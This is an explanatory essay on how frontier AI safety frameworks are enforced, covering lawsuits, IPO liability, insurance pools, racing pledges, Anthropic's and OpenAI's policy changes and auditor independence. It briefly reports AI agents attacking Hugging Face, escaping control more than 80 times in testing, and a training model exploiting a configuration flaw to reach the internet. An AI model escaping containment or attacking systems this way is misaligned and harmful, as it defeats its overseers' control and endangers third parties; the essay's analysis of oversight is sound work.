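On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July. Both claims rest on general laws that are much older than frontier AI. One is the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The other is public nuisance, the doctrine that lets a state act against conduct that endangers a whole community.

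The first claim tests more directly whether safety promises are backed. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested models under strict controls and constant oversight while it ignored or missed signs that agents were escaping, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his office calling the attack "entirely foreseeable". The complaint also covers other incidents, including access to non-public data on Australian government websites in June.

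OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major lab has identified. It told the Associated Press that it had since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

No court has ruled on any of this. A judge will have to decide whether OpenAI's statements were legally misleading and whether unsafe testing inside a company can be a public nuisance. Bonta is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, so the total depends on how the court counts violations. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If each of 80 incidents is one violation, each defendant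 would owe $200,000. But in 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The penalty was only $1,250 per violation, but the state could count individual pieces of misleading marketing. If a court counted OpenAI's public statements that way, the total could be thousands of times larger.

Bonta also wants the court to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and change how it operates. An order about testing could cost the company more than the penalties, since it might delay every later model. The case has already brought out some information, as discovery would. Bonta's office served a subpoena in October, and its complaint a month later publicized the figure of 80 incidents.

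Other states are also using consumer law against OpenAI, mostly over harm to ChatGPT users. Florida's suit, filed in June, seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The Florida Attorney General wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable as well. If that succeeded, other chief executives would have to consider their own liability, which is harder to ignore than a fine on the company.

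All deception claims penalize developers for breaking specific promises in their frameworks, so the safest response is to promise less. The state laws limit this by requiring large developers to publish a framework, but developers can still word it loosely.

### What a developer risks by selling shares

Until this year, the frontier developers with the most detailed frameworks were private companies. A company that sells shares to the public in the United States must file a registration statement. If that document contains a material falsehood, the Securities Act of 1933 makes the company liable to buyers, who don't have to prove that it meant to deceive them. They can claim the difference between what they paid, up to the offering price, and what the shares are worth when they sue or sell.

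Anthropic's filing of October 2026 makes factual claims about safety, describing how the company's Frontier Red Team analyzes each model before release for abilities that could help cyberattackers (Sharma, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*). Suppose it came out that Anthropic had been skipping this analysis when it filed, and the shares fell by a quarter from their first-day close of $97.17, to about $73. Buyers who paid $83 would have lost about $10 a share. Losses across the 980 million shares sold would total $9.9 billion, more than 3,000 times the highest Illinois fine.

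The total overstates the threat. Buyers have no claim of this kind until the price drops below $83, 15% under the first-day close. Anthropic would owe less if it could show that the shares fell for another reason. The filing also contains few promises that Anthropic could break. In it, Anthropic describes release decisions as case by case and says that assessments *may* lead to a delay. Dropping a precaution next year won't make that 2026 description false. Investors can also sue over later false statements, but they have to prove that the company lied or was reckless.

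Warning investors about risks further reduces what a developer stands to lose by breaking its framework. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic devoted nearly a third of the 335-page document to risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". An investor who later complains that the technology proved dangerous will find it hard to claim that the company gave no warning.

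A fall in the share price is itself a penalty. The seven co-founders together own about a tenth of the company, which was worth as much as $1.5 trillion on its first day of trading, so a 1% fall from that value would cost them about $1.5 billion. Outsiders can now mark down the share price, which partly restores what was missing when Jensen and Meckling's model was applied to AI. But shareholders mark it down for losses they expect to bear themselves. If breaking a promise would raise profits and harm people who don't own shares, the price could rise.

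Shareholders also have little power to enforce Anthropic's safety arrangements. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority of the board. Sharma explains that outside investors can sue to enforce the trust's terms only if they have held at least 10% of a defined group of voting shares for a year and keep them throughout the lawsuit. At first-day prices, that stake would cost on the order of $100 billion. Investors in other developers may have even less power. SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in June with terms that ban investor class actions and send disputes to arbitration or a Texas court. According to Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily*, lawyers expect someone to challenge these terms.

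### Suits by people who are harmed

Someone injured by an AI system can sue its developer for damages, and a framework can help the victim's case, because a company that wrote down a precaution and then skipped it can hardly argue that it hadn't foreseen the danger. But the victim has to show that the lapse caused the injury, which would be difficult after, say, an epidemic in which a model gave one piece of advice among many. A breach that hurts nobody leads to no suit, however reckless it was. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* reports that Anthropic also warns in its filing that legal doctrines built on human decision-making remain unsettled when an AI agent does the damage.

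The developer may also be unable to pay. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, argued that no AI company could cover a large catastrophe, citing the $125 billion in damage from Hurricane Katrina and the estimated $16 trillion that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States. Anthropic has since become much richer. It held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June and raised $107 billion in November. On paper, that money would cover the damage from Katrina, but only 1.5% of the cost of the pandemic. Anthropic has also promised about $900 billion to suppliers of computing power, who would compete with the victims for its assets if it went bankrupt.

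### What happened in the chemical industry

Frontier AI is too new to show whether unenforced promises change behavior, but the American chemical industry made similar promises. In 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The industry's trade association feared public anger and new laws, and in the late 1980s it started a program called Responsible Care. Every member had to adopt ten guiding principles and six codes of practice, on subjects such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies. Members reported their own progress, nobody from outside checked the reports, and the association didn't expel companies that fell behind.

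King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the chemical industry's Responsible Care program worked. American plants have to report their toxic releases to the government, so King and Lenox could compare members with non-members across more than 3,000 facilities. They weighted each chemical by toxicity and adjusted for each plant's size and industry. The companies that joined tended to be dirtier than others to begin with, and after the program started, members improved more slowly than non-members.

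AI frameworks are uncomfortably similar, as they also began as promises written by an industry that expected regulation. But chemical companies could measure their emissions, while AI developers still disagree about what to measure. A dirty chemical company could also benefit from the whole group's good reputation by joining, whereas each AI framework is tied to its own developer.

Later research is less discouraging. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) found that Responsible Care membership cut industrial accidents by about two-thirds, although in separate work they found that it raised toxic pollution. One plausible reason is that an explosion damages the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while pollution spreads beyond the site. If so, an AI safety framework should do more to reduce dangers to the developer itself, such as the theft of its model weights, than harm to outsiders.

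Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied companies that had promised American environmental regulators to police themselves. Companies were more likely to keep that promise where inspectors visited often, and those with poor records were the least likely to keep it. Self-regulation seems to work best alongside outside regulation, so it is a poor reason to cut the budget for inspectors.

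### Compulsory insurance

The law caps fines, and a company cannot pay more in damages than it has, so some economists and lawyers would require developers to secure the money in advance. A government could ban a company from developing or releasing frontier models unless an insurer had agreed to pay for catastrophic harm up to some large amount.

The company in the earlier example has $50 billion in assets and a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $500 billion in damage. Without insurance, its expected loss is $50 million a year, so halving the risk is worth only $25 million a year to it. Full insurance at a fair price would cost $500 million a year. If the insurer cut the premium in proportion to the risk, halving the risk would save the company $250 million a year, ten times as much.

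This works only if the insurer can tell a careful developer from a careless one. Otherwise insurance makes things worse, because a company that has passed on its losses has less reason to avoid them. Trout calls it a "net regulatory effect" when the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh this weaker incentive. An insurer can inspect the company, make it pay the first part of any loss, refuse to insure it, or fund safety research. Insurers have used these tools well in some industries and badly in others, where they underpriced risks to win customers or settled for superficial checks.

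Trout therefore argues for requiring insurance only against catastrophes, since customers and ordinary lawsuits already punish routine product failures. He would encourage the few large developers to share one specialized insurer, ideally a mutual they own together, so that no rival insurer could undercut it with lax terms. He would also bar each developer from setting up its own insurer, because the developer would then be insuring itself.

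The hardest objection is that nobody knows the right price. If experts' estimates of the yearly risk run from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, the fair premium for $500 billion of cover runs from $5 billion to $50 million, or from 7% to 0.07% of Anthropic's annualized revenue. There is no record of past AI catastrophes to narrow the range, and the models change faster than a record could build up. Insurers may also lack the money. Anthropic told investors that a single insurer might not be able to cover a catastrophic incident, and that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" could not either.

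Insurers faced the same problem with nuclear power at first. When Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, there were hardly any commercial reactors and almost no accident record. Insurers dealt with the pricing problem mainly by limiting their exposure. They pooled their money and offered $60 million of cover per plant, which was all they were willing to risk, and the government promised up to $500 million on top. Insurers now cover $500 million per site and send their own engineers to inspect the plants.

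### A pool for losses one company cannot pay

Congress later replaced most of the government's share with the industry's own money. If an accident costs more than the $500 million covered by insurance, the operators of all of the roughly 95 American reactors have to contribute up to about $158 million per reactor. Together, the insurance and these contributions would cover around $16 billion. Operators have never had to contribute. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, insurers paid about $71 million, well within the insurance limit.

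Friedman proposes something similar for AI, though he models it on the funds that American states use to pay the customers of failed insurance companies. If a developer caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all the damage, the other frontier developers would have to cover the rest, in proportion to how risky each of them was. In the example above, they would owe $450 billion between them, and a rival with a fifth of the shared risk would owe $90 billion. Friedman expects this liability to lead developers to watch one another, share safety tools and agree on common audits. They might do this well, because they understand the technology better than any regulator.

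A company might take more risks if its rivals would pay for the damage. Friedman's main answer is that the pool would pay nothing until the company at fault had run out of money. He admits that bankrupting a leading developer could be a mistake, for instance if a less careful company then bought its models. He therefore also considers letting the pool pay earlier, with the company repaying it over time.

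The formula for sharing the bill looks like a bigger weakness. Friedman suggests basing it on computing power, model size and AI revenue. These measures reflect a developer's size but little of how careful it is, so a company that doubled its spending on safeguards would owe as much as before. A better formula would need the kind of inside access that evaluators are still negotiating for, and developers will be even less willing to give it to their rivals. The pool might also give the whole industry a reason to fight any finding that one of its members was to blame. Friedman accepts that his scheme is useless unless courts find developers liable.

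The nuclear example also shows that such a pool can fall far short of the damage. The Japanese government has put the cost of the Fukushima disaster at well over $150 billion, around ten times what the American arrangement could pay. Above the limit, an American operator owes nothing more, and Congress decides what to do for the victims. Critics call the limit a subsidy because it protects the industry from its largest losses for free. Lawmakers would probably face pressure to give AI developers a similar limit in exchange for joining a pool. No payout would help anyone if AI destroyed humanity, an outcome Amodei gives a probability of between 10% and 25%. A bond could matter in that case only through what it makes a developer pay or do beforehand.

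## Do safety frameworks hold when competitors race?

Developers have mostly kept the promises that they could keep alone without falling far behind rivals. The promise to stop while rivals continue has not lasted. Anthropic withdrew its version in February 2026, having never announced a pause under it. OpenAI slowed its work in August 2026 when a model came close to a threshold. That is the best evidence so far that a framework can hold in a race, but OpenAI had several other reasons to slow down.

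### Why a sincere promise may not last

In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave the example of a flood plain. A government wants nobody to live there, so it announces that it will never pay for flood defenses. People build houses anyway, because they correctly expect the government to build levees once the houses are there. The government may have meant what it said, and its aims haven't changed, but the policy that was best to announce is no longer the best one to carry out. Economists call such a policy time-inconsistent.

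A company that pledges to pause gets most of the benefits early, when people who care about safety apply for jobs and legislators start to take the company seriously. The drawbacks come years later, when a model is nearly finished and a competitor is about to release its own. Pausing at that point won't bring the early benefits a second time.

Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) how someone can make such a promise believable. A kidnapper loses his nerve and wants to free his victim, but fears that the victim will go to the police. The victim promises silence, but once free he would have no reason to keep quiet. Schelling's solution is for the victim to give the kidnapper something to blackmail him with, so that both know the victim would be hurt by breaking the promise.

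A developer has milder options that would still bind it more than a framework it can rewrite next month. It could deposit $1 billion with a trustee who gives the money away if the company trains past a stated threshold, or it could give a regulator the power to stop a training run.

### A race between two developers

Suppose two developers, A and B, have each pledged to hold back any model whose safeguards aren't ready. Each can keep the pledge or race. The scores below are invented and cover everything a company cares about, from profit to not causing a disaster.

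| | B keeps the pledge | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the pledge | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If developer B keeps its pledge, developer A gets a payoff of 3 by keeping its own and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by keeping its pledge and 2 by racing. Racing is better by 1 in both cases, so A races. B reasons the same way, and they end up with 2 each instead of the 3 they would have had by both keeping their pledges. Trust doesn't help, since a developer that is certain its rival will keep its pledge still gains 1 by racing.

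Keeping the pledge becomes each side's best choice only if racing carries an added penalty of more than 1. With a penalty of 0.9, racing alone still brings 3.1, more than the 3 each side gets when both keep the pledge. With a penalty of 1.1, racing alone brings 2.9 and racing against another racer brings 0.9, less than the 1 from keeping the pledge, so both sides keep it. Fines or lost trust could provide this penalty, but so far both look too small.

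Suppose the other scores stay the same but racing alone is worth only 2.5, perhaps because a developer that skips its safeguards is likely to suffer the accident itself. A now prefers to keep its pledge if B does (3 against 2.5), but still prefers to race if B races (2 against 1). Each developer would race only for fear of being the only one to keep its pledge. If A thinks B will keep its pledge with probability p, keeping its own is worth 3p + (1 − p) to A, and racing is worth 2.5p + 2(1 − p). A therefore keeps its pledge only if p is above two-thirds.

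Here a conditional pledge is enough, without fines, as long as each developer can check on the other. Each promises to hold back while its rival does, and to race if the rival breaks its word. A developer that can see its rival holding back has no reason to race.

More competitors make this harder. If one racer is enough to spoil the arrangement, and a developer is 90% sure that each of four rivals will hold back, independently of the others, the chance that all four hold back is 0.9^4. This is about 66%, just short of the two-thirds the developer needs.

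### A model of voluntary commitments

*Voluntary Safety Commitments Provide an Escape from Over-Regulation in AI Development* (Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts, 2022) models a longer race, in which two teams take a series of steps toward a large prize. A safe team pays for precautions and moves at normal speed. An unsafe team moves s times as fast, but with probability r, a disaster wipes out its gains.

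When the prize is large, two unsafe teams together earn about s(1 − r) times as much per unit of time as two safe ones, so the pair does better by being safe when r is above 1 − 1/s. But an unsafe team that meets a safe one takes the whole prize. Against an even mix of safe and unsafe opponents, an unsafe team earns about 3s(1 − r) times as much as a safe one, so competition favors safety only when r is above 1 − 1/(3s). If unsafe teams are 50% faster (s = 1.5), these thresholds are 33% and 78%. When r is between them, both teams would be better off if both were safe, but competition pushes them to be unsafe.

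Punishing every unsafe team fixes this problem but also slows teams down where the risk is low enough to be worth taking. Han and colleagues instead let each team decide beforehand whether to join an agreement to act safely, and punished only those that joined and then broke it. In their model of a short race, this led to good outcomes at every level of risk.

The result depends on the other teams or an institution detecting cheats and punishing them severely enough. The model also assumes that a disaster hurts the team that caused it, so we can infer little from it about harm to the public. Safety frameworks include the voluntary part of this scheme but almost none of the punishment.

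### What Anthropic replaced its pledge with

Anthropic's pledge to pause if its safeguards fell behind always had an exception. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, describes how it changed. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, added a much wider exception in a footnote, which let Anthropic loosen them if any other developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

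Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge.

| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Pause development and release | No promise to pause |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Level 3 protections | Keep level 3 protections whatever rivals do |
| Theft of model weights by governments | Anthropic would protect against it at a later threshold | A recommendation for the whole industry |
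| AI that speeds up AI research | First threshold at fully automating an entry-level researcher's work | One threshold, at two years of 2018–2024 progress in one year |
| Future safeguards | Stricter levels to follow | A public roadmap of non-binding goals |
| Public reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | An assessment of overall risk every three to six months |

Anthropic didn't lower any existing protection, but it changed the starting point for later ones. Williams and Freund explain that the old policy began with strict requirements, which Anthropic could relax if competitors lagged. The new policy begins with looser requirements, and Anthropic adopts stricter ones if others do or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's more effective safeguard when the cost is similar.

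### The case for dropping it

Anthropic mainly argued that the danger from AI depends on what all developers do, so if it stopped and the others didn't, less careful companies would take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. According to Futurism, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

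This argument describes the first game from the position of a player who expects the others to race. It is stronger for a company in fifth place than for one of the two leaders, because a pause by a laggard changes little, while a pause by the leader also removes some of the pressure on everyone behind it. Amodei himself accepts in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

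Anthropic's second argument was that thresholds had turned out far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, which leaves the risk unclear, so it supported a long laboratory trial. The results were still ambiguous, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

Ambiguous evidence about whether a model has crossed a threshold matters a lot when declaring a crossing is expensive. Suppose the declaration would delay a model by six months. At the earlier figure of about $130 million in lost sales a week, the delay would cost $3.4 billion, while declaring the threshold not yet crossed would cost nothing. Staff judging mixed evidence would then have a strong reason to find it unconvincing. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic gave this incentive as a reason for the change, since a company that avoids declaring a crossing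 misleads everyone about the danger.

The incentive is real, but Anthropic could have removed it without dropping the pause, by asking someone with no stake in the release date to make the judgment.

Anthropic also had a technical reason for changing its policy. One of the highest security standards, designed to stop the most capable governments from stealing a model, is "currently not possible" to meet, according to the research organization RAND, and meeting it probably requires help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but it decided that this would defeat their purpose. It said openly that it was changing the policy before it reached those levels.

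### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Critics of the change say it did. One wrote that Anthropic employees had told them more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and another wrote that people had chosen careers because of it. In November 2026, the statement organized by the Center for AI Safety spread the charge much more widely. It called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and The Next Web reported that the organizers cited the February decision as evidence. The signatories also objected that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first.

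Holden Karnofsky, who had written the 2024 primer on if-then commitments, led Anthropic's work on version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he argued that the original plan never relied on ironclad commitments. He reasoned that governments would find it easier to require a safeguard if many companies adopted it, or merely agreed that it mattered. His primer had recommended escape clauses in case a less careful developer was close to building a better model. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. But he said he had always expected a first attempt at a new kind of policy to change fundamentally, and had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom.

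Critics answered that if Anthropic had meant to revisit the whole idea, it could have said so in the document. The published text supports them on this point, since Anthropic called the policy a public commitment and gave the exception much less prominence.

Williams and Freund first reacted badly to version 3.0 and then warmed to it. They compare three options Anthropic had when its safeguards fell behind: pausing and losing ground to competitors, using the exception, or dropping the pledge and explaining why. They think the third was best, because using the exception would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its model added little risk even when it added a lot. They still expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without adding any transparency.

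They also say they were less alarmed than others partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. If informed outsiders already discounted the pledge, it did little to bind the company. Version 3.0 is more honest, and the risk reports it introduced have been useful to outside reviewers such as METR. But a report admitting that the company is going ahead despite an unacceptable risk would provoke a much weaker reaction than a broken promise to stop.

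Amodei's general reply, in his November essay, is that Anthropic has already made costly choices. He adds that the company would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. This new promise to pause sets no threshold, and nobody outside the company would judge whether its condition had been met. Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, complains that Amodei doesn't explain how he would find out that AI could not be built safely.

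### Promises that depend on what rivals do

Since April 2025, OpenAI has also had an exception that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards would also have to stay more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the exception as soon as it appeared.

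Google DeepMind's version has fewer conditions. In the February 2025 edition of its framework, the company presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other organizations took similar steps.

| Developer | What a rival's conduct can change | Limits on the change |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Requirements may fall if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Public announcement, no meaningful increase in overall risk, safeguards still better than the rival's |
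| Google DeepMind (February 2025) | Adoption of its protocols may depend on others adopting similar ones | No comparable conditions |
| Anthropic (February 2026) | Safeguards may rise to match a rival's, or if rivals adopt the industry recommendations | Level 3 protections stay in place regardless |

These clauses resemble the conditional pledge that works in the second game, but they lack its verification. Each company decides for itself whether a rival has fallen short, and it usually knows little about safeguards on models that the rival uses only internally. A company that wants to relax its own standards therefore has an incentive to conclude that its rivals have fallen short.

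OpenAI's limit on overall risk is better than nothing, but it has a weakness when several companies use the same reasoning. Suppose one careless release creates a 1% yearly chance of a catastrophe, and each further release adds 0.2 percentage points. Every developer can truthfully say its own contribution is small, but if five of them follow the first, the chance doubles to 2%.

### Has a framework ever delayed a model?

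A safety framework has briefly delayed a model's release. According to a press profile reproduced on Readwise, Anthropic's staff spent almost a week checking whether an early model had reached level 3. They decided it hadn't, and the company released it a little later than planned. Anthropic also says its policy led it to build the filters against biological misuse that it switched on in May 2025. Those filters have cost it money ever since, though Anthropic calls the cost reasonable.

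Safety frameworks faced a much harder test in the summer of 2026. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "Critical" level of cyber capability if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached that level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow work on Astra because the framework required it.

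OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI also put its largest planned run on hold and extended its monitoring, which uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. The company reported "great cost and delays" to its research.

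OpenAI slowed down but continued training and testing Astra wherever that work met the new security rules. Many other tasks stayed paused. This may well comply with the framework, which requires a halt only until OpenAI itself has specified a standard.

It is hard to tell how much of this the framework caused. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face only weeks earlier. By then, according to Inc. Russia, 1,178 employees of leading AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the American government to support ways of slowing AI down if necessary. Fortune (2026) reported that some people in the industry credited the letter with the training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic.

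However, Astra took no part in the attack, according to Fortune (2026), and OpenAI began monitoring Astra more closely on the day it judged that the model might be at the Critical level. That measure, at least, seems to come from the threshold. The framework therefore probably affected how OpenAI treated Astra, while the attack explains more of the general slowdown.

OpenAI's support for the framework was also less steady than the pause suggests. In May, OpenAI (2026) described it as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*, citing the Financial Times, reports that at the end of July OpenAI dissolved the team that judged whether models posed such risks and moved the work to other teams. By the middle of August, OpenAI was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*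 (2026). The changes may improve it, since the old version barely covered what a model might do during training. But it is hard to describe OpenAI as bound by rules it was rewriting in the same month they first became a serious burden.

OpenAI stopped again in September. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that a model in training used a configuration flaw to get limited internet access on the 20th, and that the company halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days.

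Anthropic's largest known delays don't come from its framework either. It delayed its Mythos-class models mainly because of concern about cyberattacks, for which version 3.0 has no threshold. In November, according to Amodei, the company postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, although no incident had prompted it (Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). If the release slips by the same amount, the company would lose about $780 million in sales under the earlier assumptions.

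| Case | What the developer gave up | Did its framework require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's biology filters, from May 2025 | Computing power and some customers | Yes |
| Anthropic's Mythos-class models, February–June 2026 | Several months of general sales | No cyber threshold |
| OpenAI's Astra, August 2026 | Two weeks of some training, and its largest run on hold | Partly |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | 11 days of training and testing | No threshold mentioned; an incident prompted it |
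| Anthropic's next model, November 2026 | At least six weeks | No |

Anthropic used the six weeks to move more than 100 further employees to safety work, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. By then it had also found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Anthropic had no duty to pause and has none to do so again, yet it made the longest announced delay to a training run. This may show that what a company's leaders want matters more than what its framework requires. A less flattering explanation is that the delay was easier to choose because Anthropic had been a listed company for 11 days, new laws were under discussion, and METR's findings about its speed were in the news.

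### An attempt to slow down together

If no developer will stop alone, developers could try to slow down together. On 12 September, Amodei (2026) proposed a three-step plan for this in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Each company would first admit embedded evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

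Anthropic committed itself to only the first step. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) pointed out that this step lets others check what Anthropic does but doesn't slow the company down. Any real slowdown depended on other companies, as the game would predict.

Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported the idea, while President Trump rejected it and Chinese state media attacked it. Amodei puts China's developers generally six to 12 months behind, so a six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of the lead. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* estimated in December that the best Chinese open model was only about three months behind, in which case the delay would use up about half the lead.

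**Antitrust.** An agreement between competitors to slow down closely resembles an agreement to restrict output. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that it could violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law. Executives who violate the act can go to prison, and injured customers can sue for three times their losses. Existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection. Amodei therefore wants the government to permit some forms of coordination.

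The industry's request for an exemption has met hostility from left and right. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it a ruse. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that the plan would protect Anthropic from new competitors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race and doubts that the industry should police itself.

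The critics have a good point. Companies that agree to release new models less often can charge more for the old ones, and safety pacts and cartels both fail unless members can catch each other cheating. An evaluator who confirms that a rival hasn't started its next training run would be useful to either.

A law avoids much of this problem, since companies can obey the same statute without agreeing on anything with each other. American companies may also lobby for a law together. In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei says he wants regulators to have the power to block a release, or even internal training, when the risk is unacceptable. He still considers a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable".

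To verify a shared limit, companies also need something to measure. Hours after Amodei's second essay, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a moving limit on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. They argued that common standards would keep careful companies from falling behind. 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026) reports that OpenAI suggested basing thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture what a model gains from reasoning at length before it answers. OpenAI's published figures come from its internal code, so outsiders can't check them.

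A waiting period is easier to define. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for every company, so Anthropic alone is waiting less than a quarter of the time he thinks is right for all of them. The second game suggests that Anthropic could wait longer if it knew its rivals were waiting too. To confirm that they were, someone at each company would have to know when a model finished training, which of thousands of employees and AI agents had used it since, and for what.

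## Does it matter who picks and pays the auditor?

It probably matters a great deal. When researchers in the Indian state of Gujarat stopped polluting factories from choosing and paying their own auditors, auditors falsely reported compliance about 80% less often. The White House's agreement with six AI companies and Illinois's new law both provide for outside audits of frontier developers, but let the developer choose and pay the auditor.

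### Why a hired auditor goes easy

People rely on a third-party audit because they can't check the company themselves. But the company, rather than the people relying on the report, decides whether to hire the same auditor again next year.

Suppose an audit firm has n equally valuable clients and discovers a serious problem at one of them. If it reports the problem, it loses that client. If it says nothing, it keeps all n clients unless someone exposes it, which happens with probability d and costs it all of them. A firm that cares only about money will report the problem if

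d × n > 1

With 15 clients, a 7% chance of exposure is enough to keep the firm honest. With six clients the chance has to be 17%, and with two it has to be 50%. A firm with only one client has no financial reason to be honest, because it would lose no more money by being exposed than by being honest.

An AI auditor has perhaps half a dozen potential clients in the whole country, so the fear of losing one could compromise its independence. Even big accounting firms, which have thousands of clients, don't always stay independent. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other services to the company. Enron collapsed the following year in one of the largest accounting frauds in American history.

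An auditor that works for free has a milder version of the same problem. METR can review only the developers that give it access, so it could lose access to the next model if it writes a harsh report.

If someone other than the company assigns the auditor and pays a fixed fee, the auditor loses nothing by reporting honestly, and in this model even a tiny chance of exposure is enough to deter a false report. The company could still offer a bribe, so somebody also has to check the auditor's work.

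### The experiment in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plants hire and pay the auditors. The rules look strict on paper: audit teams must be recertified every two years, a firm can't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator can strike off an auditor for false reports.

Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit, while proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. So many auditors apparently weren't taking all the measurements.

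Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different system. They took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly chose about half for new rules, which lasted two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees.
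- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the repeat readings more closely earned more.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles. The repeat readings showed that 59% did. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance, and the new rules cut that by 23 percentage points. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations at the plants that hadn't chosen them, so the improvement came from the incentives and not from better auditors.

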